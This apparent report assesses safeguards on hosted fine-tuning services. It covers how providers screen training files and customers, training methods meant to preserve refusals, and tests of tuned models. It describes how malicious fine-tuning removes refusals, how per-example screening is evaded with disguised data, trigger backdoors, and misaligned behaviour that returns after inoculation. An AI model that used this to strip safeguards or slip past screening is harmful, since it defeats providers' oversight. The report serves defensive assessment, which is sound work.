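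This argument weakens as models become more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI placed even its most advanced models below High, but it said in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that several biology tests showed its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. By July it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use tools to carry out tasks, as High in biology, and in September 2026 it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The value of g may also rise, since stronger models can learn from less data, though nobody has published measurements of this on a hosted service. A provider shouldn't apply the argument to a new base model without repeating the tests.

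The safeguards argument can work for a more capable model, but it needs much more evidence. Anthropic's regular risk reports examine a model's properties together with its security controls and deployment safeguards, and a provider would have to do the same for tuned models with the refusals assumed to be gone. Any safeguard that detects some attacks and misses others is weaker than it looks when an attacker can try again. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent that inspected tuning jobs and the finished models caught 56.2% of malicious jobs, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

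1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

Filters on the finished model's answers and limits on who can open an account would reduce that, and banning a customer after one detection makes retrying harder. But no one seems to have published a test of the whole set of safeguards around a tuned model of High capability, so the safeguards argument is plausible at that level but not established.

| Ability without refusals | Incapacity argument | Safeguards argument | Decision on tuning |
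|---|---|---|---|
| Well below High | Holds | Needed only for lesser harms | Open after helpful-only and conduct tests |
| Just below High | Holds only if the gap exceeds g + e | Needed as a second defence | Open only after a worst-case tuning test |
| High | Fails | Has to hold alone | Keep closed until the provider has tested its safeguards on a model that never refuses |
| Critical | Fails | Would have to work almost every time | Keep closed |

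GPT-4.1 may belong in the top row, but o4-mini belongs in the second row for biology, given OpenAI's warning when it released the model. Models in the row just below High are the hardest to judge. A provider will be tempted to treat them as safe because they haven't crossed the threshold. These are also the models for which a customer's extra training matters most and a million-dollar tuning test is easiest to justify, since a mistake either way has serious consequences.

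Neither argument covers harms below the severe level, such as dangerous medical advice to a single user. The provider can estimate how often such harms are likely to happen by testing the conduct of ordinary tuned models, but to assess a particular customer's model, it has to test that model.

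## Screening training data and customers

A provider's first chance to stop a harmful fine-tuning job is before training starts, when it can inspect the customer's file and decide whether to accept the customer. Providers publish much less about this screening than about their training settings, and some of what outsiders know comes from error messages that customers have posted on forums.

### What each provider checks

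Microsoft gives the fullest description of its screening. Software checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the tuning job fails if any content exceeds a severity level that Microsoft doesn't publish. The four categories leave out fraud and malware, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found that tuning on harmless data weakened refusals most. Microsoft says the check covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It now lets customers tune GPT-4.1 and o4-mini too, and probably checks their data the same way, though this is an inference.

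OpenAI checks customers' training files. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning explains how it tests finished models but doesn't mention this check. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that it rejects a dataset with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or one meant to make the model produce outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies a threshold, which OpenAI hasn't published.

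Customers' posts suggest that OpenAI screens fine-tuning files for its newer models with something stricter than its public moderation tool. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini and several related models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The public tool had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very sensitive setting. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes the same experience. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer ran the public tool on 900 examples, removed the 17 it flagged and still got a rejection. Nobody has verified these reports, and customers whose files pass have little reason to post.

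Amazon runs automated tests that can flag a fine-tuning job because its data may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. AWS tells the customer to check the data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. The page lists no equivalent error for Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon also promises, in AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, not to distribute training data to third parties, so Anthropic probably never sees the files that break its rules.

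The evidence about Google's screening is indirect. In early 2025, FAR.AI's researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with 5,000 harmful examples, so whatever check Google ran at the time didn't stop them. Google may have tightened its checks since.

None of these companies' descriptions mentions a person reading the training data before a job starts. Support staff at AWS may look into some disputed rejections, but that is also an inference.

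### Who may tune a model

For most of its models, Microsoft asks for little more than an Azure subscription, which anyone can create for free. It offers customers separate staff roles, some of which allow training a model but not deploying it, so a careful company can have a second person check a tuned model before it goes live. But the customer assigns the roles, so they do nothing to stop a malicious customer.

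Access to newer offerings is sometimes more restricted. Customers need an invitation to use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 and have to go through their Microsoft account team. When Amazon first offered tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, customers had to ask to be considered, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). Neither company gives its criteria. They may be vetting for safety or just starting with a few large customers.

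OpenAI's fine-tuning guide doesn't mention an identity check. But OpenAI closed the service to new users in 2026, which works as a crude safety measure because an attacker can no longer open an account and start training the same day.

Terms of use give a provider grounds to act on what it finds. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers may have to accept terms set by the company that sells the model as well as Amazon's own. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customised Nova models already in use. If Amazon's software finds a likely violation of its terms, Amazon may ask the customer for information, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply or won't comply.

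### Setting a threshold and responding to a flag

A provider could judge each training example by itself and reject any file that contains a bad one. This would punish customers with large files. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless examples, the chance that it flags at least one in a harmless file of n examples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples and a single flag rejects the file, a harmless file of 100 examples has a 9.5% chance of rejection, a file of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a file of 10,000 is almost certain to be rejected. This is probably why OpenAI rejects a file only when it has "too many" bad examples.

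Choosing the threshold for rejecting a file is hard. A limit on the share of flagged examples is fair to customers with large files, but ten harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and they make up only 0.1% of a file of 10,000. The classifier above would flag that many in a harmless file of the same size. A limit on the number of flagged examples would instead reject large harmless files. Grading examples by severity helps, because a provider can then reject a file for one extreme example and tolerate many borderline ones.

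When a check flags something, the provider can block the job, remove the flagged examples and train on the rest, or ask a person to review it. Microsoft and OpenAI block the job. Removing examples is better for an honest customer with a few stray records in a large file, but it can ruin the result for a customer who needs those examples. For instance, a filter for violent posts that was trained without the worst of them would probably miss the cases that matter most.

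A provider also has to decide how much to tell a customer whose file it rejects. Microsoft names the category of harm, and by early 2025 its message also referred to line numbers, according to a customer's post (Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*). These details help honest customers repair their files, but they also help dishonest customers find out what gets through, and Microsoft doesn't charge for rejected jobs. OpenAI's message gives only a general reason, so honest customers have to guess what was wrong. The more detailed message is better if the provider also limits how often a customer can try again.

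### A thousand false alarms for ten finds

Asking a person to look at flagged jobs avoids most of these problems, but only if there aren't too many of them. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs, of which ten are malicious. The provider's check catches 95% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 malicious jobs

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 harmless jobs

Only about one in 106 flagged jobs is malicious. The check classifies 99% of all jobs correctly, but harmless jobs are so much more common than malicious ones that its false alarms far outnumber the malicious jobs it catches.

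A figure of 100,000 jobs is realistic. OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in the service's first eight months, so 100,000 jobs would have taken four months at most. At that rate, the provider would have about 12 flagged jobs to review each working day. One person could review them all if each took half an hour. If the reviewer had to read much of the file, work out what the customer's business does and write to the customer, each job might take a day, and the provider would need a dozen reviewers. A company the size of Microsoft could afford to employ one reviewer or a dozen.

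Reviewers' attention and customers' privacy are harder problems than cost. A reviewer who sees 105 harmless files for every malicious one will be tempted to approve the next file without much thought. If reviewers wrongly clear a fifth of the malicious jobs, the provider stops 7.6 of them instead of 9.5. Reviewers would also have to read business records that customers uploaded on the understanding that only software would inspect them.

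The ten malicious jobs are a guess, since no provider has published a figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |

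Automatic blocking might be reasonable if one customer in a hundred were malicious. But if only one in ten thousand were, it would turn away a hundred honest jobs for each malicious one it stopped. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic, since the AI auditing agent tested in 2025 would detect only five or six in ten malicious jobs at the same false-alarm rate.

### Customers who need harmful text

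False alarms fall unevenly on customers. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 jobs come from hospitals, security companies and moderation teams, and these jobs account for half of the false alarms. Their false-alarm rate would be 25%, and everyone else's about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is likely because such customers work with the material the classifiers look for.

The categories a provider screens for determine which customers risk having their data rejected. Microsoft's check could reject a psychiatric clinic's notes on self-harm. A security company's collection of malicious code falls outside Microsoft's four categories, but OpenAI, which applies all of its usage policies, might reject it.

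Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models. Microsoft's check on training data still rejected the organisation's training file for violence. Ayala wrote that the flagged examples were essential and asked whether the approval could cover training too. Nobody had posted an answer, but according to Microsoft's documentation, customers can't change the thresholds of that check, which suggests the answer is no.

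Customers can't reliably test their data in advance. A customer tuning GPT-4o through Microsoft had data rejected for violence even though OpenAI's moderation tool had passed it (Cohen, 2024, *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*).

AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes a better arrangement for models in use. Businesses with an approved purpose can adjust how Nova Lite and Nova Pro handle safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. The announcement doesn't cover training data, but the same approach would suit it. A provider could vet a moderation company once, relax only the training-data check on violent content, and then test the finished model more strictly on that subject. If the company needs only fixed labels, the provider could also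 restrict the model's output to them.

### Harm that no single example contains

Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue that no classifier can fully protect a fine-tuning service if it judges one item at a time, an approach they call pointwise.

Suppose every example in a malicious file could also appear in some honest customer's file. A pointwise check, which evaluates each example on its own, must reach the same verdict on an example in either file. It must therefore either pass the whole malicious file or reject honest customers' examples as well. The harm comes from what the examples teach the model together, which a pointwise check does not evaluate. Banks have a similar problem with people who split a large cash deposit into many small ones, because each deposit is ordinary and only the account's history looks suspicious.

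When the researchers tested this on OpenAI's service, the screening accepted their files, and the tuned models then answered multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft that they should have refused. The answers also got past a stricter monitor that the researchers had built, although it caught earlier attacks.

This confirms the argument, but the researchers demonstrated only limited harm. Choosing one answer out of four is much less useful to a bomb-maker than written instructions. The two final tests had only 61 and 39 questions, and the researchers warn that the explosives questions may include wrong answers. The argument also depends on the provider accepting some requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to classify it. The researchers describe a version without this condition for training data. A provider that banned such text entirely would lose its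 moderation customers anyway.

Davies and colleagues report that Halawi and colleagues, who attacked these services in 2024, had been more optimistic about defences and expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. The data in the 2024 attack at least looked odd, and a reviewing model rated 91.1% of the disguised conversations as unclear. A provider could reject all unclear data, but would then turn away honest customers whose data are full of part numbers or private abbreviations.

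OpenAI and Anthropic filter training data, but *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o complied with 57% of harmful requests and Claude Haiku with 72%. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

### Checking whole files and whole accounts

The limit that Davies and colleagues describe applies only to checks on single items, so the natural response is to examine many items together. They ask other researchers to develop such defences but expect difficulties, because training files can be very large and attackers can mix harmful use with many ordinary conversations.

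The auditing agent is the best public example of a check on a whole job. It misses too many malicious jobs to be enough alone, though it would make an attacker's work riskier. He, Xia and Henderson instead estimated what an example would do to the model, regardless of how it reads. The examples they ranked worst were too ordinary to justify rejecting a file, but a provider could treat a high score as a reason to test the finished model more thoroughly.

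Looking at a customer's jobs over time can turn weak signals into strong ones. Suppose that ten customers in 100,000 are malicious and that each customer submits several files, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before. If the check rejects the customer's first k files, the odds that the customer is malicious are

(10 / 99,990) × (0.95 / 0.01)ᵏ

One rejection gives a probability of 0.9%, two give 47%, and three give 99%.

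That calculation is valid only if rejections are independent, and they aren't for the customers who most need protection. A moderation company's files will fail every time for the same innocent reason, and after three rejections the formula would classify the company as an attacker. The provider therefore has to know what customers do before counting rejections against them, so vetting and screening work much better together than either does alone.

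A provider can run some account checks without keeping customers' data. Amazon uses its classifiers' scores to look for recurring behaviour in the use of Nova Forge models, without storing prompts or answers. A provider could likewise record the number and categories of files it rejected from each customer, then discard the files. But scores alone won't reveal harm that arises only from the combination of several files. To find that, the provider would have to examine the data from every job in a chain, but Microsoft lets customers delete their training files at any time.

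A customer can also open several accounts or move to another company. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI could warn one another about customers they have suspended, as banks in some countries do with suspected fraud, but none describes such an arrangement in its fine-tuning documentation.

### What screening can achieve

Screening does stop crude misuse. OpenAI's checks missed Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples in autumn 2023 but caught those of Pelrine and colleagues later that year. In 2025, OpenAI's check flagged one of the files that Davies and colleagues used for comparison, probably because it contained words about explosives. Stopping obvious attempts is worthwhile because many people who would misuse a fine-tuning service have never read the research on how to do it.

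Screening may deter attackers, but nobody seems to have measured this. An attacker who knows that the provider inspects each file and can trace it to a person or company has more to lose. The deterrent is weak when anyone can open an account for free, and stronger when the provider has met the customer.

Screening also gives a provider evidence for acting against an account. One rejection shouldn't lead to suspension, since the customer is almost certainly honest, but the provider can reasonably ask what the data are for. Suspension under the terms of use is much easier to justify when a customer can't explain a second or third rejection.

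A training file that passes screening gives little assurance about the model trained on it, because screening software does not flag most of the ordinary data that accidentally weakens refusals. A provider whose safety case relies on safeguards outside the weights can count on screening to reduce the number of attackers, but it should assume that those who get through will have a model that never refuses.

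## Training methods meant to keep safety behaviour intact

To preserve safety behaviour, a provider can add its own data to a customer's file, limit what fine-tuning can change, or alter the model before or after it. A method that reliably preserved refusals would stop malicious customers whose files pass screening and protect honest customers from damaging their models by accident.

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to keep a model's safety behaviour intact during fine-tuning. They have tested most of them on open models with eight billion parameters or fewer, because nobody outside OpenAI can change how it trains GPT-4.1.

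### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

The simplest method adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file, so that the model is trained to refuse while it learns the task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two versions. SafeTune mixes in a small set of safety examples. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, with a penalty that limits how far the weights drift.

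Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, re-tested Lisa on small open models. They tuned the models for 20 epochs to label sentences as positive or negative, using a file of 2,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave harmful answers 89% of the time after ordinary tuning and 78.5% with Lisa. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the rates were 90% and 77.5%. Lisa didn't usefully protect either model, since both still answered more than three-quarters of harmful requests.

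Li and colleagues conclude that Lisa left the customer's task largely unaffected, because accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% on these two models. But the task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Neither version had learned much, so the test can't show how much Lisa would reduce performance on a real customer's task.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the cost of training also grows with the size of the training file, which increases by 50% if added examples make up a third of the final file. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) criticises Lisa for needing large curated datasets and a lot of computing, though a provider could reuse one safety dataset for every customer.

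### Penalising change in the first words of an answer

Since refusals depend mostly on an answer's opening tokens, a provider can let training change the rest of the answer and hold the opening nearly still. Qi and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of shallow safety alignment. For the token at position t in an example answer, they replaced the ordinary loss with

loss_t = (2 / β_t) × log(1 + exp(β_t × Δ_t))

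Δ_t = log p₀(y_t) − log p(y_t)

Here y_t is the token, p₀(y_t) is the probability the original model gives it after the request and the preceding tokens, and p(y_t) is the probability the model in training gives it. The logarithms are natural, and exp is the exponential function. β_t is a positive number that the provider sets for each position. The larger it is, the sooner training stops raising that token's probability. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for later ones.

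The formula multiplies the ordinary training signal for each token by

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(−β_t × Δ_t))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ_t is 0 and w_t is 1. Suppose training then raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, which makes Δ_t about −4.6. The weight falls to 0.18 if this is the first token and to 0.0002 if it is one of the next four, but only to 0.77 if it comes later.

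When the team trained Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on 100 harmful examples, this penalty cut its rate of harmful answers from 81.6% to 1.9%, an effect about as large as on Llama-2. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks, with harmful answers measured on 330 requests.

| Customer's task | Harmful answers, ordinary tuning | Harmful answers, with penalty | Task score, ordinary tuning | Task score, with penalty |
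|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The penalty reduced performance only slightly on the first two tasks. In mathematics, ordinary tuning had raised the score from 25.5 to 41.7, and the penalty removed about a quarter of that gain while improving safety very little. The penalty did not lower Gemma's mathematics score.

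These are the best published figures for any method here, but the method's inventors produced them, using two models that are now old. The penalty covers only the opening of an answer, so a tester would also have to check for harm that appears later. If a model goes through several fine-tuning jobs in a row, the provider would have to take p₀ from the original base model every time, or small changes would add up.

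### Restricting which directions in the weights may move

SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, protects a model's refusals by restricting how fine-tuning can change its weights. The provider first identifies the directions in the weights that matter most for safety, then confines the customer's adapter to directions at right angles to them. Training can still change the model in other ways.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SaLoRA for one epoch on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and each model then refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. Li and colleagues take this as support for using SaLoRA on harmless fine-tuning jobs, but the evidence is weak because ordinary LoRA did not reduce refusals either. With ordinary LoRA, Llama refused 95 requests, up from 82 before tuning, and Qwen refused 99.

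A harder test used a training file containing 250 harmful examples. Llama complied with 96% of requests after ordinary LoRA and 84% after SaLoRA, and Qwen complied with 94% and 88% respectively. The SaLoRA results include no score on the customer's task.

### Hardening the base model beforehand

A provider can also try to make the base model resistant to losing its safety behaviour before any customer tunes it. This is convenient because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains, the provider prepares one model for all its customers and doesn't need to see their data first.

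The Booster method simulates a step of harmful training during safety training, measures how much more readily the model would then produce harmful answers, and penalises the increase. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations while teaching it to refuse, so that later disturbances do less damage. Other methods, such as CTRAP, try to make a model useless if anyone trains it on harmful data. CTRAP trains the model so that it would output a fixed error token after a simulated harmful step. That might suit models with published weights, but on a hosted service, a clinic with a few harmful examples in its training file could end up paying for a ruined model.

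Hardening methods have mostly done poorly in independent re-tests. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to four open models with seven or eight billion weights. They tuned each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, 72 runs in total. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale. At the highest learning rate, the six hardened versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after tuning, and the ordinary version scored 0.528.

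One combination did withstand the attack: a method called VAA kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But the hardened model scored 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary model. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

This agrees with earlier tests by Hossain and colleagues. Two of the seven methods in those tests, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still became harmful. Zloczower and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data overturned the original claims for RepNoise and TAR.

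In these re-tests, the attacker has the weights and can train indefinitely. A hosted provider can stop a job early, which might make hardening more useful there. But three epochs on 9,000 examples is an ordinary customer job, far below OpenAI's limit of 50 epochs, so the provider would have to set much tighter limits than it does now. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences failed by the fifth epoch, while its own method lasted for 50. Given the record of earlier methods, a provider should wait for another team to confirm this.

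Hardening looks more promising against accidental loss of safety behaviour. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with CRL averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT after harmless tuning, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 with deeper refusal training also lost less safety on harmless data. On a test of general helpfulness, it beat a fixed comparison model 49.5% of the time, a small drop from 51.8% before that training.

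A provider can also combine hardening with control over the training. *Antibody* (2026) first hardens the base model, then uses what that model has learned about safety to give harmful examples less weight during the customer's fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues left the second stage out of their survey because it requires a provider's control over training.

### Repairing the tuned model afterwards

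After a fine-tuning job finishes, the provider can try to repair the damage to the model's safety behaviour. *GradShield* (2026) lists three ways of editing the weights: projecting them back towards safe behaviour, merging them with other weights, or masking some of them. Antidote, described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), scores the weights by their contribution to harmful output and removes those that contribute most. *Safety at One Shot* proposes a repair that uses a single safety example.

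The provider could also try to repair the model with more refusal training. Li and colleagues tried this with 50 refusal examples on five small models that they had trained to stop refusing when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compliance with triggered harmful requests fell from 56% to 6%. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose from 82% to 88%. The worst result came from a version of Llama-3.2-3B without safety training. Before the repair, it complied with 10% of harmful requests that had no trigger, and afterwards it complied with all of them. Each test had only 50 requests, but these differences are too large to dismiss, so a provider has to test a model again after repairing it.

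### Remedies for emergent misalignment

Preserving refusals doesn't necessarily prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model misbehave more broadly. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that a provider selling fine-tuning through an API could use. They fine-tuned open models on four kinds of flawed data (code, legal, medical and security) and also checked whether the models could still learn harmless tasks.

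One method penalises any difference, across the whole answer, between the tuned model's predictions and the original model's. It prevented emergent misalignment, but the model then learned an unusual arithmetic task poorly, because that task required it to behave differently from the original. A customer whose task uses an unusual format or specialised notation might have the same problem.

Another remedy is to add a "persona vector" to the model's internal activity during training and remove it afterwards. To compute the vector, the provider has the model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and under a helpful one, and averages the difference in its internal activity. Because the vector already supplies the evil trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. This worked well in supervised tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the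 task.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing ordinary good answers into the training data. They picked answers that a misaligned model would be much less likely to give than a well-behaved one, and left out any refusals because refusals had made the tuned models less coherent. Randomly chosen good answers worked less well.

Inoculation prompting needs no extra data. The provider adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. The bad answers then follow the instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that this one instruction substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings while the models kept the behaviour they were trained on.

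Behaviour suppressed by inoculation can return. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of the training data, the tuned model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten training runs produced a model that did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the instruction used in training. In another experiment, inoculated models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt only told them to be truth-seeking. Customers of a hosted service write their own system prompts, so a provider can't rule out such prompts.

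Restoring the original instruction sometimes brings back less misaligned behaviour if the model was trained on its own answers. With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on another model's. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when the model's internal representations of the prompt and the instruction are similar. A provider could use that similarity to choose which prompts to test.

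*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which calls inoculation the leading defence, tests a further round of training to keep safety behaviour intact. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that mixing in the model's reports about itself generally worked better than inoculation, and that combining the two also reduced misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds the protection before the customer's fine-tuning job. After training on risky advice, one model protected this way gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on that subject, compared with 49% without the protection, and 17% of the time on other subjects, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation did better on the trained subject and about as well on others.

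### What providers use, and what an assessor would need to see

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues, but there it controls the data and the graders. No provider seems to have announced using any of these methods on customers' fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI may do so quietly, as Fraser and colleagues suspected, but Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that any such protection doesn't extend to preference tuning of GPT-4.1.

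Before relying on one of these defences, an assessor should ask for tests on the provider's own model with each tuning method it sells, because most published results cover only supervised tuning. The provider should run the same worst-case tuning tests with and without the defence. It should also report the model's general ability and its scores on real customer tasks, including some that require a large change in behaviour. If the provider uses inoculation, some test prompts should resemble the inoculation instruction.

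The results a provider needs depend on what it claims. If it only wants to reduce accidental damage, a fall from 23.4% to 3.2% on a summarising job is useful, and the provider can adopt the method now and keep testing the finished models. If it claims to stop malicious customers, it would have to show that compliance stays close to the base model's across the whole permitted range. No method has met that standard in an independent test on a closed model, so for models with dangerous abilities the assessor should still assume that a malicious customer can remove the refusals.

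## Testing each tuned model and monitoring its use

If a malicious customer's training file passes screening, the provider can still test the tuned model before the customer can use it. It also has the training file and the base model for comparison, which outside researchers testing someone else's tuned model usually lack.

### The check before first use

When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the tuned model in its 13 categories, each with an unpublished pass mark. If the model fails, the customer can see which categories it failed, and OpenAI suggests adding training examples on those subjects and tuning again. The test is apparently called "refusals_v3", according to error messages that customers posted in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and counts refusals.

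Microsoft tests tuned models for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, using the same approach as for its base models. If a model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories it failed, asks them to review the data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for the training. Neither Microsoft's list nor OpenAI's includes deception, which accounted for most of the largest hidden differences that Domingues and colleagues found between tuned models.

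Neither company describes a way to appeal. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini passed OpenAI's check after one job but failed after a second with the same data, seed and settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. The account is unverified, but it suggests that a verdict can depend on when OpenAI runs the check.

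OpenAI also tells customers to test tuned models themselves. Its own tool for this, Evals, is already read-only and will shut down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI directs them to another tool, Promptfoo. If a customer of Microsoft's service chooses automatic deployment, the model goes into service as soon as training succeeds, and the provider's check may be the only test anyone runs.

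### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a provider sends 100 harmful requests to a tuned model and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%

A model with a rate above 3% would give a clean result less than one time in twenty, so after one the provider can reasonably rule out rates that high, but not a rate of 2%. After a clean test of n prompts, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

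| Test prompts | Harmful answers | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 330 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row is there because 100 prompts spread over 13 categories leave about eight in each, so a clean overall result can hide a serious weakness in one category. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says how many prompts its check uses, so customers can't work out the bound for their own model.

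Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much people use the model. The job site Indeed sent its tuned model roughly 20 million messages a month. If one in 10,000 of those were a harmful request, a model at the 3% bound would answer about 60 of them a month.

Testing more categories creates a different problem. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of failing each category by bad luck, its chance of failing at least one of 13 is

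1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

The provider can avoid this by setting lenient pass marks, but then more bad models pass. If a category has ten prompts and the provider tolerates one harmful answer, a model that answers harmfully 10% of the time will pass that category 74% of the time. Using more prompts is the only way to reduce both errors at once, and it takes few resources.

Customers can also retrain until a model passes the provider's test. If each training run has a 20% chance of producing a passing model, a customer who runs five jobs with different seeds has a 67% chance of getting at least one. A provider should therefore count failed attempts on the same or similar files and use a larger test after each failure.

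### Prompts that a standard test doesn't contain

These bounds hold only for requests like those in the test. Dubiński and colleagues' tuned models misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled their training data.

Suppose 30% of a customer's requests resemble the training data. The model misbehaves on 20% of those and on 0.1% of everything else. Its rate in actual use is

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 0.1% ≈ 6.1%

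A standard test with no prompts in the customer's format would put the rate at about 0.1%. Adding thousands more standard prompts would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The provider has the training file, so it can correct for this by rewriting a standard set of harmful and harmless questions with the customer's system prompt, layout and kind of task. It should do this before the customer deletes the file. The customer can change the system prompt later, so the provider should also run the questions with no system prompt and with a few different ones.

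### Auditing agents

Rewriting tests by hand for every customer would be slow, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini used an AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read training examples, get a summary of the whole training file, and ask the tuned model and the base model the same question. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, rewrite those requests to match the training data, and write code. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

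The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight malicious tuned models and five harmless ones, all from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The agent audited each model 20 times. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm.

| What the agent could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
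| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the rewritten test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The rewritten test made the biggest difference. Without it, an agent that could read the data and question both models did about as well as the standard test alone.

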